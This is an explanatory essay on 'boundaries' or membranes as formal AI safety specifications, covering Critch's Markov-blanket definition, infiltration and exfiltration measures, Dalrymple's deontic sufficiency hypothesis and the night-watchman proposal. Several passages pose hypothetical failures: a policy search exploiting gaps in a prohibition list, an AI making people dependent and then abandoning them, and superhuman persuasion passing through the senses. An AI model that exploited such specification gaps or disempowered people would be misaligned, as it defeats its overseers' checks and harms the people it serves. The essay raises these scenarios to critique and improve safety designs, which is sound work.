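# Agent boundaries as formal safety specifications

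## What a boundary is and what a safety specification does

In AI safety research, a boundary is the part of a living system that approximately separates its inside from the rest of the world. Outside causes affect the inside mainly through the boundary. Cells and people both have boundaries. Since 2022, a small group of researchers has explored whether AI systems would be much safer if they provably did not violate the boundaries around people, and perhaps around other living things and institutions. To apply this idea, an engineer has to turn it into a safety specification, a formal statement of what an AI system must not bring about and with what probability.

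### From cell membranes to national borders

The idea in its present form comes from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who presented it in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) as a concept missing from utility theory, the branch of economics and game theory that describes agents by what they prefer. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, a reference page for the subject, collects Critch's examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the digital firewall around a local network, two social groups that keep apart for a long time, and a national border. Each separates an inside from an outside, though not perfectly, since oxygen passes through cell membranes and lorries cross national borders.

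Critch uses "boundary" to mean a physical or cognitive layer, not just any constraint or social norm. The layer's location does not depend entirely on the judgement of the system behind it. He also prefers to speak of living systems rather than agents, since a person who isn't pursuing any goal still has a skin, and a country whose government is at odds with itself still has a border.

Chris Lakin, who has done much to collect and explain this research, found that when he described the idea, people kept hearing "boundaries" in its everyday sense. Lakin and a pseudonymous co-author (2023) point out in *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* that someone who complains that being yelled at "crosses my boundaries" is stating a preference about how others should treat her. They also exclude lines that nobody maintains, such as the division between two similar concepts or a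 border printed on a map, whereas a bacterium dies if it stops maintaining its membrane. They therefore switched to "membranes". Critch replied that he had kept "boundaries" on purpose because many social norms are about when and how to cross a boundary, and he thought his readers gave this too little weight. In his view, a norm is different from a boundary but often governs it.

These examples differ, though, in how much they depend on what people believe. A patient's skin is there whatever the neighbours believe, but a knee-high fence keeps neighbours out mostly because they respect it. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a published dialogue between Lakin and the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. The reader observed that culture, local law and custom constrain where the boundaries of property and town sovereignty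 lie, so someone has to choose among several candidates.

### A robot on a ward

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicine between beds. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, including the positions of the robot, beds and patients, the robot's speed, and whether the floor is wet. A trajectory is a sequence of states, say one for every tenth of a second of a night shift. The robot receives observations, such as camera images, but has no direct access to the state. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on past observations and actions.

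A world model describes how the ward changes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, write it as a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations, Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. Given a state and an action, in other words, the model yields one or more probability distributions over what happens next and what the robot will observe. A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. On the ward, that number could be the probability that the robot breaks a patient's skin during one night shift, and the hospital might accept nothing above one in a million. A verifier is an algorithm that computes the number or proves a ceiling on it. The hospital switches the robot on only if the result falls in the permitted range.

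Restricting only the robot's inputs and outputs avoids the need for a world model, but it doesn't ensure that nobody gets hurt. An engineer can check that the software follows a rule such as "Never command a speed above half a metre per second". But suppose the robot is commanded to roll forward thirty centimetres into the space behind a curtain. This is harmless if the space is empty, but if a patient has fallen there, out of the camera's view, it may break her wrist. The camera image and the command are the same in both cases, so no rule about inputs and outputs can permit one and forbid the other.

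Dalrymple and colleagues argue that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while safety often depends on relations between inputs and outcomes. Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the conversation. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would have to reliably extract beliefs from an opaque neural network.

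With this approach, a guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is right. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps relative to the model should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps a second, an eight-hour shift on the ward has 288,000 steps. Even if ε is one in a million, the lower bound is about 75 percent, far below what a hospital would want. The model does not have to be complete, however. It must include the position of a patient's hand, but it can leave out the price of the medicine.

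A world model also leaves open what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a household robot whose specification requires, among other things, that no harm comes to humans. In an appendix, they offer a candidate definition of harm as a starting point. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. To apply this definition, someone has to assign a value to every outcome and choose the default. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to implement in a complex world model.

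Boundaries might help here because causation and information are quantities on which observers with different values could agree. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, conjectures that many parties are more likely to accept preferences stated in such terms than idiosyncratic ones. He calls the idea speculative but suspects there is a theorem behind it.

### The mathematics in brief

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one gives an observer no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds for an observer who already knows the third. In symbols, P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z). On the ward, the night nurse may tend to walk in when the robot slows down, because both respond to the call bell. For someone who already knows whether the bell rang, observing the nurse's movements doesn't help predict the robot's. In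 Critch's description of the world, the future is likewise independent of the past given the complete present state.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, approaches it through two chains, a human and an environment that each influence themselves from moment to moment, with the blanket between them. For a patient, the blanket is roughly the skin, the sense organs and the muscles. An observer who knew their full state would learn little more about the patient's inner organs from a description of the room. Some influences, such as X-rays, still pass straight through, so Critch calls his version an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because he separates the active boundary, through which the system acts on the world,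 from the passive boundary, through which the world acts on the system.

To say how approximate a blanket is, one needs a measure of leakage. Conditional mutual information provides it:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The formula gives how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for an observer who already knows Z. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and writes the result on two cards. Reading one card then removes the one bit of uncertainty about the other. If the writer gets the second card wrong one time in ten, reading it removes only about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the first. For an observer who saw the coin, the figure is zero in both cases, because they already know what the first card says. The coin screens off one card from the other,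 as a perfect boundary would screen off a patient's inside from the room.

Conditioning can also create dependence. Two separate fair coin tosses share no information, but once an observer knows whether they match, each toss determines the other, so they share one bit. Adding variables to a blanket therefore doesn't necessarily make it safer; that depends on which variables are added and what the observer is assumed to know.

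All of this requires probabilities, and for some events nobody can defend a single number. Hospital staff might be willing to say only that the chance of a confused patient stepping in front of the robot on a given night is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. A credal set represents such a range as a set of probability distributions, and a guarantee must hold for every distribution in the set. If one such step in ten ends in a collision, the nightly chance of a collision is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500, and the hospital can rely only on the higher figure. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend similar caution in modelling people generally. Since no model of human behaviour is likely to be both readable and highly accurate, the world model can list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must then check the specification against all of them.

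### How the idea developed

Critch began his *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022) in July. He planned to start with a gap in game theory, move on to problems he saw in discussions among effective altruists, and end with AI alignment and existential risk. The mathematical definition followed in October. Scott Garrabrant, who had been working on related questions about how to divide an agent from its environment, responded with a variant. His *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) distinguishes sorting the objects in the world into inside and outside from factoring the possible states of the world into independent parts. One can sort atoms into those that belong to Canada and those that belong to the United States, but a gene, a meme or an algorithm is not a particular set of atoms, so for these he needs factoring. He adds that a boundary preserves privacy by keeping information in and free will by keeping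 outside control out. In the comments, Critch agreed with the distinctions but wanted "boundary" to cover both operations, since social boundaries rarely follow the division of the world into particles.

In December 2022, David Dalrymple (davidad) included boundaries in a full plan for building a powerful AI system, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. A month later he named defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target for such a system. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) includes this remark, along with Mark Miller's earlier, related work in computer security on giving each process only the read and write permissions it should have. By 2024, researchers were using the term for somewhat different purposes. In Lakin's summary, which Dalrymple accepted as roughly right, Garrabrant was interested in using boundaries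 to keep causes local and the world predictable, Critch hoped for rules of cooperation between systems, and Dalrymple wanted formal prohibitions on doing harm. At a mathematical workshop that April, a small group spent an afternoon slowly reviewing the key words and symbols of a single talk, according to the Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024). By then Dalrymple had said his 2022 draft was largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, his programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Lakin put the programme's funding at about £50 million over three years.

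The 2022 plan separates jobs that a single end-to-end network would combine. AI services called modellers draft a formal world model from scientific data, and humans review it much as programmers review code. Other services, called elicitors, help stakeholders express what they want in the model's language. An agenda-setting system helps the stakeholders' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation, and version-control systems record who has approved which piece. Reinforcement learning then searches for policies that perform well against the model, while a verified simulator generates ways each policy could go wrong. A bargaining solver selects one policy, and a review process decides whether to deploy it. Once deployed, it works at a high level of abstraction and delegates detailed tasks to other policies with short time limits. Boundaries enter the plan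 through the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, Dalrymple's conjecture that a feasible, human-understandable set of prohibitions would make existential safety highly probable.

A commenter on Dalrymple's post pointed out that the credal sets must be wide enough that a dangerous policy fails in at least one member, yet narrow enough that some useful policy passes in all of them. The commenter argued that if this can work for the whole world, it should also work in a toy example, and Dalrymple reportedly agreed that building one should be possible.

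Writing a boundary specification for the ward robot would take six steps. First, the hospital has to choose whose boundaries to protect, and which other things, such as clean air, need their own protection. Second, it needs a definition of a boundary that is precise enough to calculate with. Third, it needs a method for finding an actual patient's boundary among the variables of the world model. Fourth, the specification has to distinguish violations from crossings the patient has accepted, because a surgeon's knife also goes through the skin. Fifth, it has to bound the probability of a violation in a form that a verifier can check. Sixth, patients, nurses and insurers may each want a different bound, so somebody has to combine their demands into one.

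## Choosing what the specification must protect

Dalrymple (davidad) wants the specification to consist mainly of prohibitions. Whether that is enough depends on the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which Dalrymple formulated in 2022 ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions, as opposed to the goodness of outcomes). According to the hypothesis, there is a set of human-understandable features of finite trajectories in the world model, and keeping all of them near zero would make it highly probable that humanity avoids extinction and comparable disasters (existential safety). The hypothesis also requires that keeping them near zero is feasible with high probability, using technology within reach of present science.

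Each feature assigns a trajectory a number that is zero or negative, where zero means nothing went wrong in that respect. On the ward, one feature might be minus the number of times the robot breaks a patient's skin during the night, so a shift with two injuries scores −2. The features apply to whole trajectories because a score that depends only on how the world ends up can let the ends justify the means, as Dalrymple (2023) warns in *A list of core AI safety problems*. If the hospital looked only at the state of the ward in a month's time, it would count a patient whose bruises had healed by then as unharmed.

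These requirements are in tension because a longer list of prohibitions rules out more catastrophes but leaves fewer policies that comply with all of them. In a later comment, davidad called paralysis, where the system does nothing, the most likely failure mode.

Dalrymple expects that if the hypothesis is false, people will find out before deployment, so that the attempt ends in "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible if the prohibitions turn out to be infeasible, because the verifier will approve no policy and nobody will switch the system on. It is less plausible if they turn out to be insufficient, because the verifier only checks policies against the features on the list. If the list omits some way of killing everyone, a policy that uses it can pass unless people notice the omission themselves.

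### Why prohibitions rather than values

A more ambitious target for AI alignment is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Dalrymple looks for a property Q of trajectories that lies between this and bare survival:

all principles that humanity's CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

So a world that satisfies all those principles also satisfies Q, and a world that satisfies Q still has people in it. Dalrymple thinks there is a vast gap between satisfying all the principles and merely still having people, and he hopes that boundaries supply a natural property somewhere in that gap.

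He aims lower mainly because human values are hard to specify and small errors can be disastrous. He proposes to "de-pessimize" instead, which means specifying the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a handful of limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. He compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which one can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding anything about music.

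In his 2022 post, Dalrymple also considers the objection that nobody has a formal specification of their wishes in their head, and that people judge formal statements badly even when these are only a few hundred lines long. On this view, it would be better to refer directly to the informal ways people judge plans. Dalrymple replies that these are buggy and inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He cites laws as a precedent, since drawing increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad seems to have reduced bad things overall. On length, he notes that at least three people have reviewed every one of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. But programmers also find many bugs after release by watching what the software does, and a specification meant to prevent extinction can't rely on that.

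Dalrymple says the absence of a catastrophe is still hard to specify, mostly because it is hard to connect human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system can act. He also treats Q as temporary. The coalition that launches the system might limit its top-level policy to some number of decades, while others work on the more ambitious problem. In 2023 he estimated about a 30 percent chance that the whole plan would work in time.

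### Three injunctions

In his 2024 dialogue with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple named three things he wanted to forbid: doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, "at the most ambitious", excluding humans from cooperation. He took this division from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity. In Cullity's *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation* (2018), the corresponding ideas are concern for how other people fare, respect for the ways they express themselves, and cooperation with them on things worth doing together. Cullity argues that these are three independent foundations of morality, whereas many philosophers have tried to derive morality from one of them or to combine them in a master principle.

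Harm and autonomy relate fairly directly to boundaries. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, suggests that people stay alive if their physical boundary remains intact and escape manipulation if their mental boundary does. On the ward, a robot that crushes a patient's hand breaks through her skin. A device that moves her hand by stimulating the nerves in her arm leaves her uninjured but takes over part of her active boundary, through which she acts on the world. An engineer could forbid both without knowing what she wants. Lakin compares this to respecting a bacterium by leaving its membrane alone, which doesn't require asking about its preferences.

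Lakin didn't see how boundaries would help with cooperation and asked for an example. Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to identify the humans in a world model, then defining a cooperative game in which they are the players. He was thinking of an AI system that predicts people so well that it would otherwise treat them like background characters in a video game. Lakin had been thinking along similar lines. If someone could simulate your brain from a detailed scan, he argued, you would no longer be sovereign from their point of view, and the boundary would stop being a useful abstraction. Dalrymple's proposal would still count you as a player. He added that he hadn't thought much about this direction. Boundaries would supply only the list of players, so the rules for bargaining between them would have to come from elsewhere.

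Turning Cullity's foundations into injunctions also changes them. In a review of the book, Thomas Hurka (2018) explains that Cullity identifies factors that contribute to a verdict on a particular act, rather than giving verdicts or principles that yield them directly. These factors can conflict. A nurse deciding whether to stop a frail patient from walking to the bathroom alone has to weigh the patient's welfare against the patient's wish to decide for herself. Cullity discusses such questions of paternalism at length, partly to answer the charge that theories with several foundations offer no useful guidance when those foundations conflict.

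A verifier can weigh considerations only if someone has specified how. Dalrymple's version avoids much of this weighing because it restricts only what the system does. A robot that neither pushes the patient nor holds her back complies with both injunctions, whatever happens to her on the way. Prohibitions of this kind can't conflict, since a system can always obey all of them by staying idle. Conflicts become possible once the specification also includes duties. For example, a system that has to supply clean water may need to lay a pipe through land whose owner objects.

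### Whose boundaries count

Dalrymple agreed with Lakin's summary that the specification should protect the boundaries of moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally. These are humans first, then to some degree animals and plants, and maybe nations and institutions. The definition of a boundary doesn't provide this ranking. A bacterium's membrane fits the definition at least as well as a person's skin, and if the ward's specification protected both equally, killing bacteria with antibiotics would count as much as killing people.

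Groups make it harder to choose which boundaries to protect. A commenter on Lakin's post argued that friends, families, companies and neighbourhoods also have boundaries, because the connections between their members make them act somewhat like a single being. Any measure general enough to find both bacteria and people would probably find these groups too, so the commenter wanted to give most of the weight to the boundaries of individual humans. Lakin asked why one shouldn't just hardcode humans. The commenter accepted this as a backstop but asked what would then happen to dogs, or to people outside the group that the system protects. Another reader wondered about a company whose employees all work remotely, where the only coherent boundaries may be the employees' own bodies.

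Even for a single person, somebody may have to choose where the boundary lies. Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, who raised the point about property and towns in a comment on the dialogue, guessed that boundaries found without such a choice might be enough to preserve life, but he listed cases that made him doubt it. When does a fetus get its own boundary? If the body's boundary depends on continued metabolism, is euthanasia always a violation? How much of which toxin may one person give another, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and many people serve alcohol?

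Measurement can help answer some questions about what the specification must protect. A toxicologist can say what a given dose of ethanol does to the liver. But an observer could measure every causal influence between a pregnant woman and her fetus and still not know whether the specification should protect one boundary or two.

Miyazono sees an advantage in letting developers choose which boundaries a specification protects, because they could adopt the ones that local law already protects, which would make a system easier to deploy. But boundaries were attractive partly because observers with different values might agree on them, and people who disagree with the law will also disagree with a specification based on it.

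### Harms that cross no boundary

Cancer starts inside the body. In a passage that opens the discussion *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple says that his plan probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of it, because a system that intervened would come into conflict with preserving the boundary. He expects the plan to work against violence and pandemics, since a bullet or a virus comes from outside. (Surgery with the patient's consent would need a separate rule.)

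A reader of Lakin's post tested the idea on seven acts, and davidad answered each. Roughly, davidad's criterion is whether the act makes a simplified model of the person less accurate than it otherwise would have been. The model assumes that the world affects the person only through the usual channels.

| Act | Violation? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech uses the normal flow of information through the senses. Damaging sounds would be different. |
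| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Food, water and air need goals of their own. |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact. |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets. |
| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | They keep the usual control over whether to accept it. |
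| Offering a bad trade to someone who has just seen an advert | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency but doesn't corrupt it. |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works like familiar ones. |

People can die from lack of food, water or air without anyone crossing their boundaries, so the separate clauses covering these needs matter as much for survival as the boundaries do. Lakin and Dalrymple expect to need only a "tractably small" number of these clauses. One commenter suggested extending boundaries to property, so that destroying crops would be a violation. The reader who had posed the seven cases objected that the food sources in question belong to a farmer, who could consent to their destruction or sell the land to someone who wants it for another purpose. The people who depended on the harvest would then have no boundary to invoke.

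Air is also difficult to protect because many systems can pollute it at once. Another commenter imagined AI systems that each add a small amount of toxic gas to the atmosphere. A verifier might find each one harmless alone, although a billion of them would make the planet uninhabitable. To prevent this, the clause has to limit total emissions and divide that limit among the systems.

Dalrymple calls advertising a weak point of the concept. He says that advertising is already "pretty bad" and that a superhuman persuader could do far more damage through the ordinary senses. He suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans. Human-level AI supervisors, isolated from the outside world, would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. In a later comment, he proposed that until someone works out how to align AI with human values,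 highly capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. This would rule out general-purpose chatbots at that level of capability, which is a lot to give up to fix this weakness.

A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* doubted that any formal clause could exclude AI-powered propaganda that drives people effectively insane. A specification used to check whether an argument misleads someone about what is good would have to define what is good, which prohibitions were supposed to avoid. Dalrymple replied that under his plan, people first settle the moral questions with help from AI systems no smarter than they are, and a superintelligent system then argues only that a policy meets the specification.

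That addresses persuasion during the design stage. For the deployed policy, Dalrymple would penalize divergence from the course the world would have taken without powerful AI. He would also make the world model highly uncertain about human behaviour, so that leaving people alone would be the best way to keep divergence small. The commenter asked how he would define divergence, since anything useful the system does will indirectly affect what people think and do. A definition would have to allow these effects but still exclude propaganda.

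### Whether a finite list can be enough

A participant in the discussion about the deontic feasibility hypothesis argued that no finite list of prohibitions ensures existential safety. In his example, an AI automates the entire economy and waits until humanity can no longer run civilisation without it. It then stops maintaining the machines, and people die out without the AI ever having crossed anyone's boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft and therefore a violation. But this applies only if the AI made a promise, and a measure of causal influence across the skin doesn't detect promises.

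Dalrymple had already given a better answer when he explained why he wanted a formal specification. Q has to limit some of the most important bad outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. An AI that let the power stations and farms fail would violate this minimum. Such a failure is therefore a counterexample to a specification made only of boundaries, but not necessarily to one that also guarantees a minimum of resources.

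However, the features apply to finite trajectories, and Dalrymple wants a shutdown timer, after which nothing that happens affects the system's score. Suppose the system runs for twenty years and shuts down on schedule. If nobody else can operate the farms by then, people will starve in year twenty-one, but the verifier would not detect this because it checks only the first twenty years. The specification would need another clause requiring that people can take over before the timer expires.

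The same participant argued that most people would have approved of killing Hitler in 1940. If humanity's extrapolated volition endorses some violations, it doesn't imply Q, and the first arrow in Dalrymple's scheme fails. This matters little for a stopgap, because a system that refuses to carry out a justified killing gives up some good but doesn't endanger humanity's survival, unless that killing was the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

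Other critics looked for ways to hurt a person without touching the boundary. One reader of Lakin's post imagined a man who remembers what his acquaintance Steve cares about, creates minds that Steve would care about, and tortures them without telling him. People could add a clause against this, but an AI that wanted to hurt Steve could think of methods that no human would, so the reader expected that banning every method humans can find would do little good. Another commenter argued that any definition of the boundary either leaves easy ways to destroy someone without piercing it, or includes so much that people cross each other's boundaries all the time and only consent distinguishes the permitted crossings.

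The reader is right that the argument about Steve assumes an AI that already wants to hurt him. A related problem can still arise in Dalrymple's plan without any such wish, because the plan searches for policies that score well. If a gap in the list makes a high score easier to reach, the search may find it. Existential safety requires much less than Steve's happiness, which helps Dalrymple. A list can miss many ways of making Steve miserable and still cover the ways of killing everyone. But nobody has yet produced such a list and shown that it covers them.

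### Losing ground slowly

People could also lose their resources or influence without any single event looking like a violation. Dalrymple's verdict on the bad trade allows this. Suppose that every month a household voluntarily makes trades with an AI system that cost it one percent of its remaining wealth. After ten years it has about 30 percent left (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30), and nobody has crossed its boundary. The resource floor would eventually stop these losses if it covers the household's wealth and not just its daily consumption.

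People's influence is harder to protect. If machines do nearly all the work, employers and governments may have less reason to listen to people, even if everyone is healthy and well supplied. The shutdown timer is meant to let people change course periodically, and Dalrymple notes that this depends on most of them remaining "physically and mentally intact". They would also need enough power to make their decision count. A rule against excluding humans from cooperation might secure that power, but it is the least developed of the three injunctions. The penalty for diverging from a world without powerful AI might also help, since people in that world would have kept their jobs and votes. But the penalty would have to distinguish a loss of influence from the economic changes people wanted from the system.

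### The night-watchman proposal

So far the question has mostly been what an AI system must not do itself. Dalrymple's hypothesis implies that the system must eventually also prevent violations by other people and machines. In a footnote, he explains that only the effects of the system's own actions would count during an initial period, while it builds planetary-scale infrastructure. After that, the features would presumably register violations by others too.

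In August 2022, Dalrymple described such a protector on Twitter as a "night watchman". It would score the world by its worst-off citizen, counting both boundary violations and any shortfall in access to natural resources. This differs from minimizing the total number of violations. Lakin considered that option in his reply about Hitler but disliked it because it came close to utilitarianism. Under Dalrymple's rule, small benefits to a million people can't justify a severe violation of one person. But if one citizen has already suffered a severe violation that the system cannot undo, preventing lesser harms to everyone else no longer improves the score.

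Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, arrived at a similar idea independently in *A night-watchman ASI (artificial superintelligence) as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The term comes from political theory. Robert Nozick popularized the idea of a night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman assumes that researchers already know how to build an aligned AI. The United States and China might then agree to build one that prevents invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. It would also block the construction of rival superintelligences that could stop it. Neyman learned only after writing the post that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had been thinking about nearly the same thing in 2022. In a comment on the post, Lakin points readers to his dialogue with Dalrymple, the wider work on boundaries and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis.

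The two proposals protect different things, however. Neyman would leave single murders to ordinary police, whereas Dalrymple's rule would count each one as a violation. Neyman also gives his watchman duties that have little to do with boundaries. For example, it would stop a country from claiming a large part of the universe too early, even though an unoccupied galaxy has no boundary to violate. One commenter thought such extra duties would make governments less likely to agree.

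Another commenter on Neyman's post listed gradual disempowerment and AI-assisted propaganda among the catastrophes that would remain possible under a peacekeeper, although enforced peace might reduce the pressure on states to compete economically. Some commenters saw the peacekeeper itself as the danger, because a single system with a monopoly on force comes close to global authoritarianism. Neyman answers that its role is narrow and that the major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus.

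Even the narrow role requires someone to decide what counts as an invasion. A commenter asked what the watchman should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a state began killing a regional minority that then tried to secede. Neyman expects the major powers to settle the foreseeable cases by compromise before they switch the system on, possibly with an explicit exception for Taiwan, and to appoint a body to interpret the rules afterwards.

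## Defining a boundary and measuring what leaks across it

To protect its patients, the hospital needs a definition of a boundary that it can use in calculations. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system as (a) a part of the world with (b) a boundary around its viscera, where (c) the boundary has an active and a passive part, and (d) the boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain all four properties. "Viscera" is his word for everything inside the boundary, so a patient's viscera include her brain as well as her gut. Properties (a) to (c) lead to two formulas for leakage. Property (d) mainly helps distinguish violations from crossings that the patient has accepted.

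### Splitting the world into four

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, in which the complete state at time t, W_t, determines the probabilities for W_{t+1}. He splits W_t into the environment E_t, the boundary B_t and the viscera V_t, and splits the boundary into an active part A_t and a passive part P_t. Each split must account for everything exactly once, so V_t, A_t, P_t and E_t together determine the whole state.

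For a patient on the ward, V might contain the state of her brain and organs, A the state of her muscles, and P the state of her eyes, ears and touch receptors. E would contain the robot, the beds and everyone else. The four parts don't have to be separate regions of space.

Critch stresses that these variables describe literally everything, whereas a hospital's world model will be much coarser. A coarse model can show leaks that don't exist. If the modellers forget to include the patient's ears in P, a nurse's words will seem to pass from the room straight into the patient's brain. A coarse model can also miss real leaks, such as damage to the liver if it has no variable for that organ.

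Some features are hard to assign to A or P. Critch puts a feature in A if the viscera mostly control it, and in P if the environment does. But the temperature of the patient's skin depends on both her blood flow and the air in the room. In the comments on Critch's post, Garrabrant objected that both sides, or neither, will seem to control some features. He suggested defining A as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all information flowing out of the viscera, and P as the smallest part that contains all information flowing in from the environment, which would allow A and P to overlap.

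Critch replied that the Shapley value could settle such cases. This game theory rule divides credit between contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Suppose blood flow alone would explain 40 percent of the variation in skin temperature, room air alone 50 percent, and the two together all of it. Blood flow adds 40 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 45 percent. Room air gets the other 55 percent, so skin temperature belongs to P. In a ward with steadier heating, the same feature might belong to A. Garrabrant accepted that this method can always force a split, but he doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

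### The four missing influences

Each of the four parts could affect itself and the other three in the next time step, which makes sixteen possible influences. A perfect boundary rules out four of them.

| Present state | Next V | Next A | Next P | Next E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (viscera) | allowed | allowed | **absent** | **absent** |
| A (active boundary) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
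| P (passive boundary) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| E (environment) | **absent** | **absent** | allowed | allowed |

The environment must not directly affect the viscera or the active boundary. Light can affect the patient's brain only through her eyes. The viscera, in turn, must not directly affect the environment or the passive boundary. Other people can learn what she is thinking from what she says or does, but not by reading her brain.

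The definition bans direct influence from E to A, which is easy to overlook. If a nurse lifts a sleeping patient's arm, the environment has changed the position of the patient's muscles without going through the patient's senses. The definition counts this as a leak even though nothing has entered the patient's body.

These rules concern single steps, so they allow for memory. Suppose the patient and the nurse both remember a conversation they had yesterday. Her brain and the room share information that is no longer in her eyes or ears. Under Critch's definition, this shared memory isn't a leak, because at each step her memory comes from her own brain a moment earlier. It would be a leak if the definition required the inside and the outside to be independent given the boundary at the present moment.

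### Infiltration and exfiltration

Real boundaries never block the four influences completely, so Critch measures how much gets through. His two measures use conditional mutual information:

Infil(φ) = Agg_t I((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}); E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

Exfil(φ) = Agg_t I((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}); V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

Here φ is a probability distribution over histories of the world, and Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum.

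Suppose an observer knows the patient's complete present state, including her boundary, and wants to predict her viscera and active boundary one step later. Infiltration is the average number of bits by which learning the state of the room reduces the observer's uncertainty. If the room affects the patient only through her senses, infiltration is zero, because the observer already knows what her senses have registered. Exfiltration is the corresponding number for an observer who knows everything outside her viscera and then learns the state of the viscera. If both are zero, Critch calls the boundary a perfect information boundary.

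Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, and treats exfiltration as a privacy issue. He admits that some of both always occurs, since viruses get into people and brain activity affects the surrounding fields. In his view, humans are distinctive because they actively try to reduce both.

Conditioning on P_t lets the formula detect influences it would otherwise miss. If P_t and E_t are independent fair coin flips and the next state of the viscera records only whether they match, E_t alone gives no information about that state, but the formula correctly measures one bit of infiltration.

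The formulas don't determine which side is the living system. Swapping V with E and A with P turns infiltration into exfiltration and vice versa. So if a patient has a perfect boundary, the room around the patient has an equally perfect one, and the room's "viscera" are everything except the patient. Garrabrant was comfortable with this symmetry and thought the theory did not yet need to treat agent and environment differently. But whoever writes a safety specification has to say which side to protect.

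### A worked example

Suppose each of the four variables is a single bit. E_t is a fair coin, tossed again at every step and independent of V_t, A_t and P_t. The passive boundary copies the environment (P_{t+1} = E_t), and the active boundary copies the viscera (A_{t+1} = V_t). With probability 1 − q, the viscera copy the passive boundary (V_{t+1} = P_t), which is how the environment is supposed to influence them. With probability q, they copy the environment directly (V_{t+1} = E_t).

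The observer knows V_t, so it can predict A_{t+1} with certainty. Only V_{t+1} is uncertain. If P_t is 1, V_{t+1} will be 1 unless the environment overwrites it with a 0, which happens with probability q/2. The observer's uncertainty is therefore H(q/2), where H(x) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability x.

Now the observer also learns E_t. Half the time it matches P_t, and V_{t+1} is certain, because both routes lead to the same value. The other half of the time, V_{t+1} depends on whether the environment overwrites it, and the uncertainty is H(q). On average, H(q)/2 remains. Infiltration per step is therefore

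H(q/2) − H(q)/2.

| Probability of an overwrite (q) | Infiltration per step, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 |

For small q, infiltration is about q/2 because half the overwrites produce the value the viscera would have had anyway. Exfiltration is zero for every q because neither the coin nor the passive boundary depends on the viscera.

When q = 0, the viscera copy the passive boundary, which copies the environment, so the environment determines every value the viscera take two steps later. Infiltration is still zero, because all of this influence passes through the passive boundary. A commenter on Lakin's post made this point about people, saying that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can hijack you only through the attack surface. Advertising and superhuman persuasion are awkward cases for boundaries because a lie that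 someone hears adds nothing to infiltration, whatever its effect on the person who believes it.

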